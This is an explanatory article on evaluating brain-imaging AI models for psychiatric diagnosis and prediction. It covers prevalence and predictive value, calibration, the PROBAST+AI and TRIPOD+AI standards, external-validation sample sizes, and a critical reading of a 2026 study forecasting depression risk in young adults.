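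### The people who come to a clinic

A psychiatrist usually needs to know which disorder a patient has, how it is likely to develop, or which treatment will help.

Of 100 people referred to a hypothetical clinic, 40 have depression, 40 have another disorder, such as anxiety or bipolar disorder, and 20 have no disorder. A model trained on depressed patients and healthy volunteers labels 75% of the depressed people and 25% of the well people as depressed. Because many brain differences occur in several disorders, it might also label 70% of the people with other disorders as depressed. It would then give 30 + 28 + 5 = 63 positive results, of which 30, or 48%, would be right. A positive result would therefore raise the probability that a patient has depression only slightly, from the 40% rate among everyone referred to 48%.

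To show that a model can guide the choice of treatment, researchers need data from a trial that assigned treatments at random, and they have to show that the model identifies people who do better on one treatment than on another. Predicting recovery on one drug isn't enough, because someone with a 60% chance of recovering on it might have the same chance with psychotherapy or no treatment at all.

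### Prevalence and predictive value

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right. It depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who are ill:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The table shows what happens when 2,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 75%.

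| Prevalence | Ill people with a positive result | Healthy people with a positive result | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 250 | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 300 | 400 | 43% | 92% |
| 5% | 75 | 475 | 14% | 98% |

Many imaging studies recruit similar numbers of patients and controls, so their results resemble the top row. Screening the general population for an illness that affects one person in 20 would produce the results in the bottom row. The 98% in that row is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of the people screened were healthy to begin with.

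A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 3 for this test. At a prevalence of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19. For 75% of positive results to be right, a positive result would have to multiply the odds by 57, raising them to 3:1. With the same sensitivity, that would require a specificity of about 98.7%.

These figures apply only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. But screening would find more people with mild symptoms, whose scans are probably harder to tell from those of healthy people.

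### Calibration

Many models give a probability of illness. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes, so that about 70 of every 100 people with a predicted probability of 70% are ill. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks people and would stay the same if every probability were halved.

A model trained on equal numbers of patients and controls will overestimate the risk wherever the illness is rarer. If prevalence is the only difference, researchers can correct a logistic regression by changing its constant *b*. For a prevalence of 5%, they add ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, which turns a probability of 75% into 14%. Overfitting also tends to push probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, and changing the constant doesn't fix that.

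The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking calibration with a graph of predicted probabilities against observed outcomes. The graph needs many participants to be precise. If only 20 participants have a predicted probability near 70%, the observed share who are ill has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Researchers often fail to properly evaluate a model's calibration and its ability to separate people with and without the outcome, even for predictions with serious consequences. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, found that only 5% of the studies that developed a model had evaluated both correctly. Among external validations, the share was 28%.

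### What a scan adds to what the doctor knows

Before ordering a scan, a doctor knows the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. Researchers should therefore compare a model that uses all of this with one that also uses the scan, testing both on the same new patients.

*Predicting the onset of internalizing disorders in early adolescence using deep learning* tried to predict depression in children aged 9 to 12. With brain measures alone, the AUC was about 0.56 to 0.60. Adding other kinds of information raised it to at least 0.90. The brain measures alone were clearly weak predictors, but determining how much they contributed to the combined model requires comparing it with a model that leaves out only the brain measures.

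Studies also rarely compare models with doctors. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 imaging studies from 2025 that were relevant to neurosurgery. Only 17 compared the model with human experts, including one of the 26 that classified patients.

In psychiatry, it is difficult to compare a scan with a clinician's interview because the interview usually defines the correct diagnosis, and when it does, the scan can't outperform it. Researchers could run a fairer test by scanning people at their first appointment, following them for a year or two, and checking whether the scan or the first interview better predicted the diagnosis that clinicians eventually settled on.

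### A review of 555 models

Diagnostic Imaging's *Meta-Analysis Finds High Risk of Bias in 83 Percent of AI Neuroimaging* describes a 2023 review of 555 models for psychiatric diagnosis. The reviewers rated 461 models (83%) as having a high risk of bias and judged none applicable to clinical practice. They considered the sample size inadequate for 398 models (72%) and found no calibration check for any model. On average, the papers left out more than a third of the information the reviewers looked for.

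The reviewers used PROBAST, a 2019 rating tool with 20 questions about the participants, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. For example, raters consider whether the study had enough participants and whether the people who made the diagnosis knew the predictor values. According to *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, a high risk in any of the four areas makes the overall rating high.

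A high risk of bias means that a model's reported performance could be systematically wrong, usually too high. The rating doesn't give the size of the error, so the 83% is not the share of models that don't work. The reviewers did not test the models, and they acknowledged that the lack of a suitable benchmark may have led them to overestimate the risk. But they also describe samples of more than 200 people as acceptable, which is fairly lenient. With 200 test participants, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of six percentage points either way.

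The review covers papers published up to March 2022. *Potential Clinical Applicability of Deep Learning in the Diagnosis of Major Depressive* (2026) found some of the same weaknesses in more recent work on depression. Most of the 35 deep-learning studies of functional MRI it examined, published from 2020 to 2024, lacked external validation. Thirty of them used all or part of the same dataset, from 17 hospitals in China. When dozens of teams develop models on the same people, the field as a whole can overfit to those people, even if each team keeps its own test data separate.

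One of the 35 studies did test its model on outside datasets. Accuracy fell from 78.8% on the Chinese and Japanese data used for development to 70.0% on a dataset from China and 69.1% on one from Russia. These are good results for depression, but they are ordinary rather than balanced accuracies.

### What PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI require

Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, updated the rating tool to cover AI methods better. It now has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Separating the two makes sense because a model can be developed well but tested in a misleading way, or the reverse. Raters can also judge whether the participants, predictors and outcome suit the intended use. A study of healthy volunteers and people with long-standing schizophrenia would be a poor match if the intended use were diagnosing a first episode.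 According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, one high-risk area is enough for a high overall risk rating, as in the original tool.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist with 27 items, plus 13 for the abstract. It covers what researchers should disclose about a model and its evaluation, whether they used simple regression or a deep network. A poor study can satisfy the whole checklist, but readers would then be able to see its problems.

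Sulaimanov and colleagues found that none of the 91 studies they reviewed fully followed this checklist and a similar one for medical imaging. Three-quarters of the studies included external validation, but that share is probably higher than in the field as a whole because the search required terms such as "external validation" or "generalizability".

### From a published model to a clinical test

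Researchers first need to settle the model's weights, the software that prepares the scans, any correction for the scanner, and the cut-off for a positive result. After cross-validation, they still have to choose or train one final version. If they later fine-tune it or replace the pretrained encoder, the earlier test results no longer apply.

They then need to calculate how many people an external validation requires. Suppose they expect a sensitivity of 75% and want a margin of error of five points. The number of patients needed is

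0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 288.

To include about 288 patients, the study needs about 1,440 participants if 20% of the people tested are ill, and about 5,760 if 5% are. Measuring calibration well could take more participants.

External validation can use existing scans, but a prospective study recruits people as they arrive at a clinic. The study should include people with uncertain diagnoses or several disorders, and the clinicians who make the final diagnosis shouldn't see the model's output. Researchers should also count failed scans. If 10% of patients move too much or can't tolerate the scanner, a test that detects the disorder in 75% of the rest detects it in only 67.5% of all patients.

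Even an accurate test may not improve care, for example if doctors ignore the result or would have given the same treatment anyway. To find out, researchers can randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the test, then compare treatment decisions, symptoms and side effects. Such a trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in remission from 37% to 42%.

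Collins and colleagues list separate guidelines for these later stages: DECIDE-AI for early use in clinics, SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for trial results. They also warn that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A validation shows how a model performed on particular people at a particular time, so a hospital with a new scanner or different patients needs to check the model again.

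Many models reach patients without all this evidence. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models already in use across medicine. Researchers had externally validated only 27% of them and had checked calibration during development for 32%, so a model's use in a hospital is weak evidence that it works.

Regulatory clearance is stronger evidence, but it applies only to a product's stated purpose. Clearance to measure the volume of the hippocampus, for instance, isn't clearance to diagnose depression. Anyone considering a psychiatric scan should check the intended use in the regulator's own records. In the roadmap mentioned earlier, the American Psychiatric Association still treats brain imaging only as a candidate for future assessments.

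### Predicting depression four years ahead

In August 2026, Du reported in *Chinese scientists develop ‘brain-reading’ AI model to help predict depression risk* that a model had predicted which 19-year-olds were more likely to develop depression at 23, and that results from an independent group of patients supported the predictions. The study, *Deep learning reveals a neurocomputational mechanism predicting depression risk in adolescents* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim.

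Lu and colleagues used functional MRI scans of 1,332 people aged 19, taken while they watched videos of angry and neutral faces. One network condensed each person's brain response into 256 numbers. The researchers trained another network to recognise emotions in faces, and varied how strongly general concepts of emotion influenced it. When this influence was too strong, the network misclassified more neutral faces as angry or sad. The researchers then scored how closely each person's brain response resembled the network's output, once with a suitable level of influence and once with an excessive level.

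For the forecast, the researchers used data from 725 people who had no clinically relevant emotional symptoms at 19. They classed 195 of them as high-risk at 23 because their symptom scores were in the top quarter of the whole sample. Those scores combined anxiety, depression, phobias and eating problems, so a high-risk person did not necessarily have depression or any other diagnosis.

The full model's AUC was 0.77 in cross-validation. A baseline model without brain data, which used sex, research site, handedness and a measure of family stress, had an AUC at least 0.045 lower. For predicting the symptom score itself, the baseline explained 18.9% of the variation, and adding the brain scores raised this to 20.2%. Most of what the full model could predict therefore did not require a scan.

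The baseline also left out symptoms at 19. Someone just below the clinical threshold at 19 is probably more likely than others to have a high symptom score at 23, and the brain scores were related to symptoms at 19. The brain scores may therefore partly reflect symptoms that a questionnaire had already recorded. Lu and colleagues could check this with their existing data by adding the earlier symptom scores to the baseline.

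They report an extremely significant difference in AUC between the models, but they calculated its significance from 100 repetitions of cross-validation on the same people, which can greatly exaggerate it. The improvement may still be real, since the standard error of the AUC is only about 0.02 with this many people.

The independent group had 134 patients with depression and 62 healthy controls, aged 19 to 25. Lu and colleagues reused the network that condenses brain responses, which is a useful test of that step, but they trained a new classifier on this group and measured its AUC, 0.80, by cross-validation. The patients were already ill, so the result can't confirm a forecast. That would require following a second group of healthy young people for several years.

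The brain scores of people with alcohol use disorder, anorexia or bulimia did not differ significantly from those of controls. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the marker is specific to depression. But the anorexia and bulimia groups had only 52 and 41 people, and the study does not report whether the scores can distinguish depression from these disorders.

The forecast therefore supports the claim that the model can predict a symptom score, though not a diagnosis of depression, in new people recruited and scanned in the same way. It does not show that the model works at other hospitals or that the result would help a clinician. Nobody could use the model unchanged at a new site, because the research site is one of its inputs. Lu and colleagues call for validation in larger, independent clinical groups. *Brain imaging marker may predict depression risk years before symptoms*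 (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, notes that no validated brain-based test can reliably identify which young people without symptoms will develop them.

An AUC of 0.77 roughly corresponds to 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In this sample, where 27% of people counted as high-risk, about 46% of positive results would be correct. If the goal were to find the 5% of people who will develop an illness, only about 11% of positive results would be correct.

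### Wrong results and research use

A false positive can cause distress, leave a misleading entry in a medical record and lead to treatment with side effects. A false negative can delay care, especially if a doctor trusts the scan more than the patient's account. Mistaking bipolar disorder for depression can lead to treatment with antidepressants alone, which can trigger mania in some people. These errors may be more common in groups missing from the training data. Lu and colleagues, for example, included only white participants in their main sample.

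Whether a test does more good than harm depends on what happens after a positive result. Decision curve analysis expresses this as

net benefit = (true positives / people tested) − *w* × (false positives / people tested),

where *w* is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. Testing nobody has a net benefit of zero. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 5%, there were 75 true positives and 475 false positives among 2,000 people. If *w* is 1/9, the net benefit is 0.011, so the test does slightly more good than harm. If *w* is 1/4, it is −0.022. The same test might therefore be acceptable for offering someone a follow-up appointment, but not for starting medication.

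A marker that is too weak for diagnosis can still be useful in research. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes a study of structural brain markers for depression. The researchers accept that the markers explain so little of the variation in depression that doctors will probably never use them, but argue that they can help scientists learn which brain regions are involved.

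Weak markers could also help researchers choose participants for prevention trials. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of an illness that would otherwise affect 5% of people. A trial would need about 1,800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the trial accepted only people who tested positive on the 75% test, about 14% would become ill without treatment, and it would need only about 610 participants. But finding them would take about 2,200 scans. Scanning therefore makes sense only if treating and following a participant costs much more than a scan, and if a cheap questionnaire can't select people just as well.
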